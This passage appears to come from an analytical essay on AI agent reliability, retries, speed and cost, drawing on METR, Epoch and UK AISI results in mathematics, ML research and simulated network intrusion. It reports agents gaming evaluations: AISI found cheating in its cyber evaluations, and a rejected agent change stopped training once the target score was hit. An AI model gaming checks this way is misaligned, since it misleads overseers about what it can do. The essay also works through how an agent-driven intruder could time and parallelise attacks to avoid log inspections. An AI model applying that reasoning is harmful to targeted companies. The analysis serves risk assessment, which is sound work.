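Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish agents with the same success rates. Zhao gives three hypothetical agents with identical horizon curves, whose hazards are falling, constant and rising. On tasks at the 50 percent horizon, two runs both succeed 33, 36 and 43 percent of the time, respectively. When the hazard rises steeply, nearly every run succeeds on a task that ends before the steep part and nearly every run fails on one that goes beyond it, so runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. When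 the hazard is flatter, the outcome of each run depends more on chance.

On METR's data, Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard in any model. For the five most capable models tested on METR's original tasks, repeated runs of the same task had the same outcome so often that even a constant hazard was a poor fit. In the larger set of tasks, Zhao also found evidence against a constant hazard for most of the ten leading models, but for none of them when he kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on.

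These results depend on several assumptions that nobody can check with METR's data. One is that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. This is doubtful because METR took its short and long tasks from different collections, though Zhao got similar results from the HCAST tasks alone. Another is that an eight-hour task behaves like a four-hour task that carries on for longer. If it doesn't, a "rising hazard" may only mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human time, and not describe what happens during the task.

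Testing that assumption requires versions of the same task at several lengths. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) describes such an experiment, with nine models and 10,664 runs of generated tasks. A geometric decline, which a constant hazard per step produces, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed almost perfect up to some length and then collapsed. This supports Ord's original idea for tasks that are chains of similar steps. But the experiment compared only geometric, linear and threshold shapes, none of which has a falling hazard, so it couldn't have supported his later view.

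Whether the hazard rises or falls during a task is still unresolved, but the value of a second attempt doesn't depend on the answer. The agreement between runs was observed directly, and it shows that agents often fail a task for a reason that is still there on the next attempt. Even if Ord's half-life model is right about each individual task, retries would help less than the textbook formula predicts, because some tasks would have much shorter half-lives than others.

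### A plan with ten stages

Most harmful plans need several things to go right in turn. If a plan has ten stages and an agent gets one try at each, with a 50 percent chance of success each time, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.1 percent. Ord's model gives the same figure for an 80-hour task and an agent with an eight-hour half-life.

If the agent checks its work at the end of each stage and gets up to five tries at each one, it completes each stage 96.9 percent of the time and the whole plan 73 percent of the time, assuming the tries are independent and the check is perfect. It makes about 17 tries on average before it finishes or gives up. An agent that had to start over after every failure would need about 1,330 runs for the same 73 percent chance, so most of the gain comes from saving progress between stages.

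If failures cluster as they did for GPT-5, the same five tries give each stage a 66 percent chance of success and the ten-stage plan only about a 1.5 percent chance. Unlimited tries would raise the plan's chance to 1.7 percent. The agent succeeds half the time on its first try in both cases, so the difference between 73 percent and 1.5 percent comes entirely from assumptions about the second through fifth tries.

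The 1.5 percent figure is reassuring only if the agent has to follow one fixed plan against one target. An intruder can look for a route made up of stages the agent always completes, which needs no retries, or move on to another company. If the stages at each company were drawn independently from the same mix, the agent would have about a 78 percent chance of succeeding at one or more of a hundred companies. The draws wouldn't be entirely independent, because an agent that lacks a skill at one company will also lack it at the next. The actual chance therefore depends heavily on how much of a failure is due to the target and how much to the agent, which METR's tasks weren't designed to measure.

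Switching to another AI model might also help, if the two fail on different tasks. Epoch AI's mathematics results give a hint of this, since GPT-5 Pro twice solved a problem that no other model had solved.

The 73 percent figure depends just as much on how reliably the check catches failed tries. If the check passes one failed try in ten, the agent builds later stages on faulty work, and the plan's chance of success falls from 73 to 32 percent even when the tries are independent. A failure that sets off an alarm ends the plan immediately.

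### Erdős problems, where one success is enough

Mathematics is a good field for studying repeated attempts because a computer can check a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all still unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The conjectures have no task length in METR's sense because no human had solved one.

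An agent has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A program called Comparator then checks whether the proof is valid. It is built to withstand cheating, so an agent gains nothing by changing a definition to make the conjecture trivial or by adding the desired conclusion as an axiom. In another project that accepted ordinary written proofs, thirty expert referees had to review 39 submissions.

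Five models each made one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models solved none. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the cost at roughly $10,000 per solution, which they say may be modest for an important open problem. A 3 percent success rate would be useless in most jobs, but it was enough to produce two new theorems here, where the 66 failures cost only money.

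Epoch made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and changes to the agent's setup. Across all attempts, including those in the benchmark run, the model solved five conjectures at least once. The total cost was over $220,000.

| Conjecture | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution | Agent's working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sets of numbers with distinct subset sums) | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
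| 74 (infinite graphs that are nearly bipartite) | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 (prime factors of sums of pairs) | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 (graphs that contain every tree of a given size) | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 (how many edges a graph can have without a given pattern) | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Astra's successes were heavily concentrated in a few conjectures. It solved five, including two that it solved on every attempt, and failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 others, each of which it tried two to five times. Across both groups, 14 of 192 attempts succeeded, or about 7 percent. If each attempt had had the same 7 percent chance of success regardless of the conjecture, the same number of attempts would have solved about a dozen conjectures instead of five.

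Every solution to the three additional conjectures cost more than the $300 limit, so the rise from two solutions to five shouldn't be credited to repetition. Repeating the benchmark run under that limit might have added no solutions. Astra had already disproved conjecture 1 during the benchmark run, at a cost of $405. It exceeded the limit because OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices and Epoch had calculated its costs using a cheaper model's prices. Epoch later corrected the costs and left that solution out of the score.

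The extra solutions were also expensive. The benchmark run cost about $20,000 and solved two conjectures, while the remaining $200,000 or so added three, at about $67,000 each. A systematic search could probably cost less per solution, since some of the money went on re-solving the same conjectures and trying different setups. An intruder who can test each result as easily as Comparator does might still consider $67,000 a good price for a rare success.

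Astra may still be able to solve some of those 56 conjectures despite its 172 failures, because an agent with a 20 percent chance at a particular conjecture would fail three times in a row about half the time. But the failures make it unlikely that Astra's average success rate across those attempts was above about 1.7 percent. At that rate, it would need more than 130 attempts to have a 90 percent chance of solving a given conjecture. If its successes were concentrated on a few conjectures, many of the others would take far more.

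Two months later, other people had solved some of the conjectures on which Astra had repeatedly failed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that such announcements often leave out the number of attempts, which makes them "a numerator without a denominator". Unless a developer publishes that number, readers can't tell from a list of solved problems whether its agent solves such a problem on half its attempts or on one in a thousand.

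## How long agents take and what an attempt costs

An agent can make as many attempts as its time and budget allow, so one with a low success rate is more likely to succeed eventually if attempts are quick and cheap. There are fewer published figures on the speed and cost of attempts than on time horizons. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the METR tasks they complete, and METR attributes much of this difference to agents taking fewer actions. They can often write code in one go where a person would write, test and revise it, and they have less to look up. Many agents also write code much faster than human engineers.

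METR's comparison leaves out failed attempts, which matter because an intruder may have to wait through several before one succeeds. An agent that gives up after five minutes leaves her time for many more tries, but one that runs until it reaches its time or token limit could take longer to fail than to succeed.

Running times can differ widely even between successive models from one company. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes an early tester's trial in which Opus 5.5 audited and fixed a codebase of 200,000 lines in under three hours. Its predecessor, Opus 5, took more than 20 hours and used 2.5 times as many tokens, so Opus 5.5 was at least 6.7 times as fast. Fewer tokens explain a factor of 2.5, and the remaining factor of 2.7 or more must come from faster writing, less waiting or more work in parallel. One customer's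 trial is weak evidence of typical speed, but it shows that a long run isn't a sign of ability, since the better model finished sooner.

### One fast agent or many slow ones

In July 2026, agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in 11 days with one engineer supervising. Porting means rewriting software for another language or system. The port covered 535,496 lines, or about 48,700 a day, and used about 50 workflows. This total doesn't show how fast any one agent worked. Each workflow would have averaged about 970 lines a day if all 50 ran side by side for the whole 11 days, but about 48,700 a day while it was running if they ran one after another.

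Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* reports that another early tester of Opus 5.5 moved 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day, a job that could have taken an engineering team several weeks. This claim has the same problem, because without knowing the size of the team and the number of agents, we can't work out how much faster one agent was than one engineer.

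For a defender, the difference between fast agents and many agents matters most when each step of an attack needs the result of the previous one. Extra agents then save little time, so the attack will finish much sooner only if the agent is faster.

### What does not speed up

Agents often have to wait for things that take as long for them as for a person, such as a test finishing, a model training or a colleague replying. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours, including two hours of waiting for machines. An agent that works ten times as fast does the other six hours of work in 36 minutes. With the two hours of waiting, the task takes it 2.6 hours, so it is only about three times as fast overall.

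If H is the human time, W the part spent waiting and s the speed-up on the rest, the agent's running time is

T = W + (H − W)/s

Even an infinitely fast agent would need two hours for this task, so it could be at most four times as fast as the person. If half of the eight hours were waiting, the tenfold speed-up would make the agent only 1.8 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

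Waiting also reduces the number of attempts an agent can make. One agent could fit 30 attempts into a day if it did the whole eight-hour task ten times as fast as a person, but only nine if it couldn't shorten the two-hour wait. Running more copies can make up the difference if they can all wait at the same time, but not if they are all waiting for the same thing, such as a backup that runs once a night.

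METR's roughly 1,000 runs of a new model should take about a day. But the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to review suspicious runs.

AI companies face the same limits in their research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), a growing share of hard-to-automate tasks in researchers' work and a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold OpenAI back as agents take over more of the work. But some jobs have become much quicker. Testing an experimental tool at OpenAI used to take several days and now takes one, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

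Research as a whole seems to have sped up less. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026), citing the news site The Defiant, reports on METR's 11-week review of Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI use. The account is third-hand, but a factor of two is plausible for a company whose agents are several times faster than people at only some of the work.

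### What agents do with more time

RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research problems that METR published in 2024, compared agents and human experts under equal time budgets. That year's agents made quick progress and then stalled, while the experts kept improving. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

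Those agents are long out of date, but the comparison showed a problem with any single figure for speed. An agent can reach a modest result much faster than a person and never reach a good one. Comparing agents with people by time is also awkward because an agent can use many computers at once, and an hour with 32 expensive chips isn't equivalent to an hour with a laptop.

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed comparing what people and agents achieve for the same amount of money instead. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it and a person achieve the same improvement. Suppose a person can make a program 1 percent faster for every $1,000 of effort, while an agent gains 2 percent from the first $1,000, reaches 3 percent at $3,000 and then stalls. The person also reaches 3 percent at $3,000, so that is the agent's expenditure horizon. The agent is better value only on smaller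 budgets.

The measure combines labour, tokens and computing for experiments. It also uses the size of the improvement, whereas the time horizon records only whether an agent passed or failed. It works only while agents run out of ideas sooner than people do. If an agent kept improving faster than people at every budget, the two curves would never cross, so there would be no horizon.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

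METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight specified chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR first estimated what it costs for people to make an improvement. Two leading contestants recalled spending about 140 hours on six contributions that together gave a 9.8 percent gain, or about 14 hours per 1 percent. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussions. The estimates were too low for those six contributions, so METR scaled the model's estimates up by 58 percent, which gave about 16 hours per 1 percent. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1 percent, which METR rounded to $2,500.

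This figure leaves out general reading and thinking, so the true cost is probably higher. It also leaves out computing, but the two contestants spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 each on that, or around $280 for each of their roughly 25 records. One of them said that the bottleneck was ideas, not computing.

METR then started six AI models from the 78th record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each had 32 chips for experiments and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. The agents could run experiments in parallel, so they spent less time waiting. They used up their token budget about twice as fast as agents in an earlier setup with eight chips, according to an informal comparison by METR.

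The resulting expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR ran the final programs again. The other four had horizons of $600 or more. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1 percent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. He rejected some of the other changes as brittle, including one that stopped training as soon as the model being trained reached the target score.

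The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed human cost. Changing that cost tenfold changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and the lowest assumed cost puts GPT-5.5 ahead. The size of the gains is more certain because METR measured it directly, and it is small compared with the estimated $250,000 of human labour that went into the contest.

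The agents weren't obviously faster than people here. At $150 an hour, Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work. If the agent spent its $10,000 evenly over five days, it would have taken about 40 hours to spend that much. METR thinks its setup wasted money on experiments, so a better setup might be quicker, but agents evidently aren't several times faster than people at every kind of work.

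METR explains the early stall by comparing research to picking apples. An agent can reach only certain kinds of improvement and soon has few left to find, while people can reach more of the tree. This also explains why paying for a second run doesn't double the gain, since the second run mostly finds the same improvements. Repeated attempts are similarly less valuable when failures cluster on particular tasks.

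GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 levelled off early, whereas GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars. For these three, each doubling of the budget brought a roughly similar improvement. An assessor who stopped every run at $500 would miss much of the difference between the two groups.

For a harmful task with a fixed goal, a more useful measure may be the least an agent has to spend to reach a chosen score, which METR (2026) describes in its survey of ways to compare agents. If the agent can't reach the score however much it spends, the measure has no finite value. An intruder cares about this figure, and if she can't hire a human professional, it doesn't matter to her that one could have done the job for less.

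### Newer models and longer runs

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR's test didn't include the newest models of the time, such as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5. The company Prime Intellect included them in a related contest, which concerns only the optimiser, the part of training that adjusts the model. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models and ranks the models by how much of the gap between a starting score and a target each one closed.

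| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by its best result | Listed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |

The 24-hour percentages follow from the listed scores. The newer Opus 5 closed more of the gap than Opus 4.8 in about the same running time. Fable 5 was only slightly ahead of Opus 5 after a day, and much of its final lead may come from running three times as long. These results aren't expenditure horizons, because they include neither costs nor a human comparison, but they suggest that recent agents can use days of running time that the agents of 2024 would have wasted.

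Long runs are also a problem for evaluators. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and tested it on five tasks, including a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun. A run as long as Fable 5's would have taken up most of that period. An agent that needs a month to do something dangerous could pass such a test because the evaluators would run out of time before it finished.

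METR's expenditure horizon also covers only agents working alone. A later METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Bravansky and Mahamud, 2026), measured how much human effort the better of two models saved. It randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave each person eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains a model. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show how much faster either group was than people working unaided.

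### What an attempt costs

On tasks at their 50 percent horizon, current agents cost roughly 3 percent as much as a person, according to an essay on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The cost per task has risen sharply, which the essay attributes to agents taking on longer tasks. Longer tasks also cost more when people do them, and the essay finds no rise in the ratio of agent cost to human cost.

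Ord had raised the worry behind this calculation. If the tasks agents can do become three times as long each year and the cost of doing them also triples, agents stay as cheap relative to people as before. If costs grow faster, part of the progress on METR's chart comes from rising spending, and a task can be within an agent's ability but too expensive to be worth doing. Redwood's figure suggests that costs haven't grown faster on METR's kind of tasks, but it is a poor guide to work that needs expensive experiments, as the NanoGPT runs did.

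OpenAI's spending on agents for its own researchers shows how much people use them when money is plentiful. Fortune (2026) reported daily figures for mid-August, and TechRadar reported those for the next two months. The figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, so the company's own costs may be lower.

| Researcher | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
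| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

The Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that running time also rose, from 0.5 to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, where a workday is one agent running for eight hours. According to Infobae, the rise began in May. By mid-October, over two thirds of researchers had run at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth had run at least 16.

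An agent workday measures running time, so it isn't equivalent to a day of human work. The 5.7 workdays come to about 46 hours of running time per calendar day for each researcher, or roughly two agents working around the clock. Some of that time goes on failed attempts, and OpenAI's agents still fail more often than they succeed on tasks of two to eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly argues that OpenAI's August figure of 3.1 agent workdays for every eight hours of human labour shows how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

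The October figures also allow a rough estimate of the cost of running an agent for an hour. If a tenth of researchers spend at least $23,000 a day and another 40 percent spend at least $2,400, average spending is at least $3,260. Dividing by 46 hours gives about $70 an hour, assuming that both figures cover the same people and that 5.7 is an average. That is nearly half the hourly wage METR assumed for a researcher, so the cost of running agents isn't always negligible, and any savings depend on how much work they finish in an hour.

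### How many attempts fit into a day or a budget

In the invented break-in, a professional needs eight hours and the agent takes 25 minutes per attempt. If the professional charges $100 an hour, her work costs $800. At Redwood's figure of 3 percent of the human cost, each attempt by the agent would cost $24. One agent could make 57 attempts in a day for about $1,370. The median OpenAI researcher's daily $2,400 would pay for 100 attempts, which two agents could make in a day. A budget of $23,000 would pay for about 958 attempts, and making them in a day would take 17 agents.

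These attempts are cheap enough that the intruder is more likely to run out of time than money. For work like the NanoGPT runs, money runs out first, since $2,400 would cover only about a quarter of a run that costs the full $10,000. An agent running on stolen computers might not have to pay at all, and then only time and the number of machines would limit it.

Running time also affects how likely somebody is to notice an attempt before it ends. If the company's security team inspects the logs every four hours, it has about 30 chances to catch a five-day operation in progress. Sean Heintz, a developer at the software company Clio, said he left Opus 5.5 working unattended overnight for more than 18 hours, which would span at least four inspections. A 25-minute break-in that starts at a random moment has about a one in ten chance of overlapping with an inspection.

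Extra copies let the intruder make more attempts without giving the team more time. A hundred agents starting together would finish all the attempts that $2,400 buys in the same 25 minutes, with the same one in ten chance of an inspection. But a hundred simultaneous log-ins from one employee's account would be much easier to notice than one, and an automatic alarm could go off before the next inspection.

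## A simulated network attack in the UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds imitation company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, and has AI agents try to break into them. The best known is The Last Ones, which has about 20 computers across four sub-networks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The agent starts inside the network without any passwords and has to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, two and a half times as long as for the invented break-in.

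### Thirty-two steps and no defenders

The attack has 32 steps in a fixed order, from surveying the network to taking it over. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps fall into nine milestones, and an attempt earns credit for each one it reaches. An attempt that stalls halfway still gets a partial score, whereas METR's time horizon counts it as a failure.

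Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. That is about 4 percent of the $2,000 an expert would cost for 20 hours at $100 an hour, which is close to Redwood Research's estimate of 3 percent for METR's tasks.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the simulated network has no active defenders or defensive tools, and that an agent faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm elsewhere. A wrong move only uses up tokens, and the agent can then try something else. Most failed attempts therefore probably end with the agent stuck when the budget runs out.

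| Model | AISI's report | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in its training. The first GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and the two May figures from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

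Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and Mythos Preview averaged 22 in its first ten attempts. Three of those ten attempts completed all 32 steps, so the seven that failed must have averaged about 18. If an agent were equally likely to fail at every step, it would need a 96.3 percent chance of getting past each one to finish 30 percent of the time, and its failed attempts would stop after about 12 steps on average. Mythos Preview's failed attempts got further than that, which suggests that its main obstacles came late in the chain.

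Other models also stalled at particular points. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), matched Opus 4.6's progress up to step 11 and then stopped advancing. AISI notes that the curves don't show whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

Opus 4.6's ten failures illustrate how poorly a time horizon may predict results on a single task. METR put the model's 50 percent horizon at about 12 hours. If its success rate fell with task length as steeply as Opus 4.5's, it would complete a 20-hour task 43 percent of the time, and the probability of ten failures in a row would be about 0.4 percent. Even with a horizon of five hours, the bottom of METR's confidence interval, that probability would be only 2 or 3 percent. The Last Ones probably contains something that Opus 4.6 could rarely or never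 do. GPT-5 similarly failed a third of the tasks near its own horizon on every attempt.

### What three successes in ten mean

If Mythos Preview has a 30 percent chance of finishing on each attempt, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 97 percent of the time. The clustering of failures barely lowers this figure, because clustering makes retries less useful when nobody knows whether the agent can do the task at all, and Mythos Preview has already done this one.

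The 30 percent is uncertain, though, because three successes in ten attempts give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 percent. If the true rate were 7 percent, ten more attempts would have only a 50 percent chance of producing a success. For six successes in ten, the interval is 26 to 88 percent. The two intervals overlap so much that these attempts alone can't establish that the newer checkpoint is better.

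AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates a network with industrial equipment, provides other evidence that it is. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished it and got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office systems, while the newer checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version had a fair chance on one network and perhaps none on another, so a success rate of 3 in 10 should not be read as the share of companies that an agent could break into.

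Suppose the first failed attempt raises an alarm and the company shuts the intruder out. The agent then gets one try, and its chance of completing The Last Ones falls from 97 percent to 30 percent. If only half of all failures raise the alarm, the chance is about 46 percent. Both figures assume that nobody notices an attempt that is going well, so they overstate the agent's chances. If each of the 32 steps had a 5 percent chance of alerting a defender who ended the attack, 19 percent of the otherwise successful attempts would finish, and the agent's chance with one try would be about 6 percent.

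AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once it had access to the network, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This is the right reading of the test, because a 30 percent success rate is high enough to threaten a company where nobody is watching for attacks, but a company with a competent security team can infer very little from it about whether it is safe.

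### Longer attempts and cheaper attempts

AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the 100-million-token limit, and expects that a larger budget would have produced better results. An intruder with 200 million tokens could make two attempts, for a 51 percent chance of at least one success, or let one attempt run twice as long. The rising curve suggests that the longer attempt would succeed more than 30 percent of the time, but it doesn't show whether the success rate would exceed 51 percent.

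Recent models gain more from higher token limits than older models do, so a test with a low limit understates their capabilities more. In mid-2026 AISI reported that raising the limits changed both how capable the best models looked and how fast they appeared to be improving.

Running many cheap attempts is little more useful than running one if the agent gets stuck in the same place every time. A full attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, cost an estimated $1.19, so the $85 for one Opus attempt would pay for 71 of them. But DeepSeek's model got less far on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and wasn't among the best at hacking even then.

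More capable models soon got further in the simulation. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete it.

### AISI's cyber time horizons

AISI also calculates time horizons for hacking from a separate set of shorter tasks, in which the agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a small self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. It reports horizons at an 80 percent success rate, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes.

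In November 2025 AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple them in a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, which would increase them nearly sixfold in a year. With any single model left out, the second estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

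The tasks had become too easy to show how far above the trend Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were. Only six take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted its token limit. Because the models almost never failed on the longest tasks, AISI can't estimate the task length at which they start to fail.

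The limit is 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a fortieth of the budget for The Last Ones. At Opus 4.6's cost per token in that test, this comes to about $2. AISI keeps the limit low so that old and new models face the same conditions, and because without it models succeed too often for AISI to calculate horizons. An intruder has no reason to stop at $2, so these horizons understate what she could do with the same model.

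METR's method is similar, but its tasks cover software more broadly and it has measured human times for a larger share of them. AISI calculated from METR's results that 80 percent horizons on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Mythos Preview included. The agreement between the two organisations' trends makes it less likely that either comes from a quirk in one set of tasks. It is weaker evidence that the horizons themselves are accurate, since both organisations have few measured human times for long tasks.

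Task length and running time can also differ widely on the hacking tasks. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a task that AISI said could take a human expert about 12 hours. That is about 70 times as fast, compared with the "several times faster" that METR gives as typical.

In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Some of the successes counted in these success rates may therefore depend on scoring decisions, as they do at METR.

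### Other tests of hacking ability

The security company Irregular runs its own tests, which give success rates instead of time horizons. In one set, called FrontierCyber, agents look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
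| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the challenges Irregular labelled hard than on those it labelled medium, so the labels poorly predict how difficult a challenge is for an AI.

Repeated attempts are better suited to finding flaws than to attacking a running network. Someone searching for flaws can usually work on her own copy of a program, where no security team sees her failures, and she can check whether a suspected flaw is real before she uses it. If 30 percent of her attempts succeed, the failures use up little more than tokens. The danger increases when she moves on to somebody else's computers, where the defenders' response matters again.

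Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the response from sceptics, who said that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of hacking tests. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview each finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. This supports the comparison, but both models may be dangerous.

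### A network with stronger protection

In April AISI said that networks without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from a security company and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the network has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The results below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

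| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median running time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly completed The Last Ones but failed every time here, so success on a weakly protected network did not predict success on a better protected one. The change from no successes to success on every attempt is also larger than the improvement on Irregular's tests, which cover many different challenges. On a single range, a moderate gain in skill can change constant failure to constant success if the older model lacks one thing that the attack requires.

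A model that succeeds in all twelve of its attempts may still be well short of near-perfect reliability, because one with a true success rate of 78 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of doing the same. Still, retries add little at these rates. An intruder who expected one attempt in ten to fail would gain far less from a second attempt than an intruder with Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones.

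The conditions favoured the agents in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which would normally make them refuse such work. It had also turned off one built-in Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake gave the agents more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though it didn't give them any passwords. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, which made it quite different from most companies' networks.

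Zero Energy had automated software that tries to block attacks on individual computers, but no security team, human or AI, to investigate an alarm and respond. Press accounts have misdescribed the defences of both ranges. Digital Today wrote that AISI's simulation for GPT-5.5 included defences, which AISI contradicts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* called Zero Energy weakly defended, a description that fits The Last Ones.

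Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. That seems fair, since many companies are less well protected than Zero Energy.

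### What a defended test would measure

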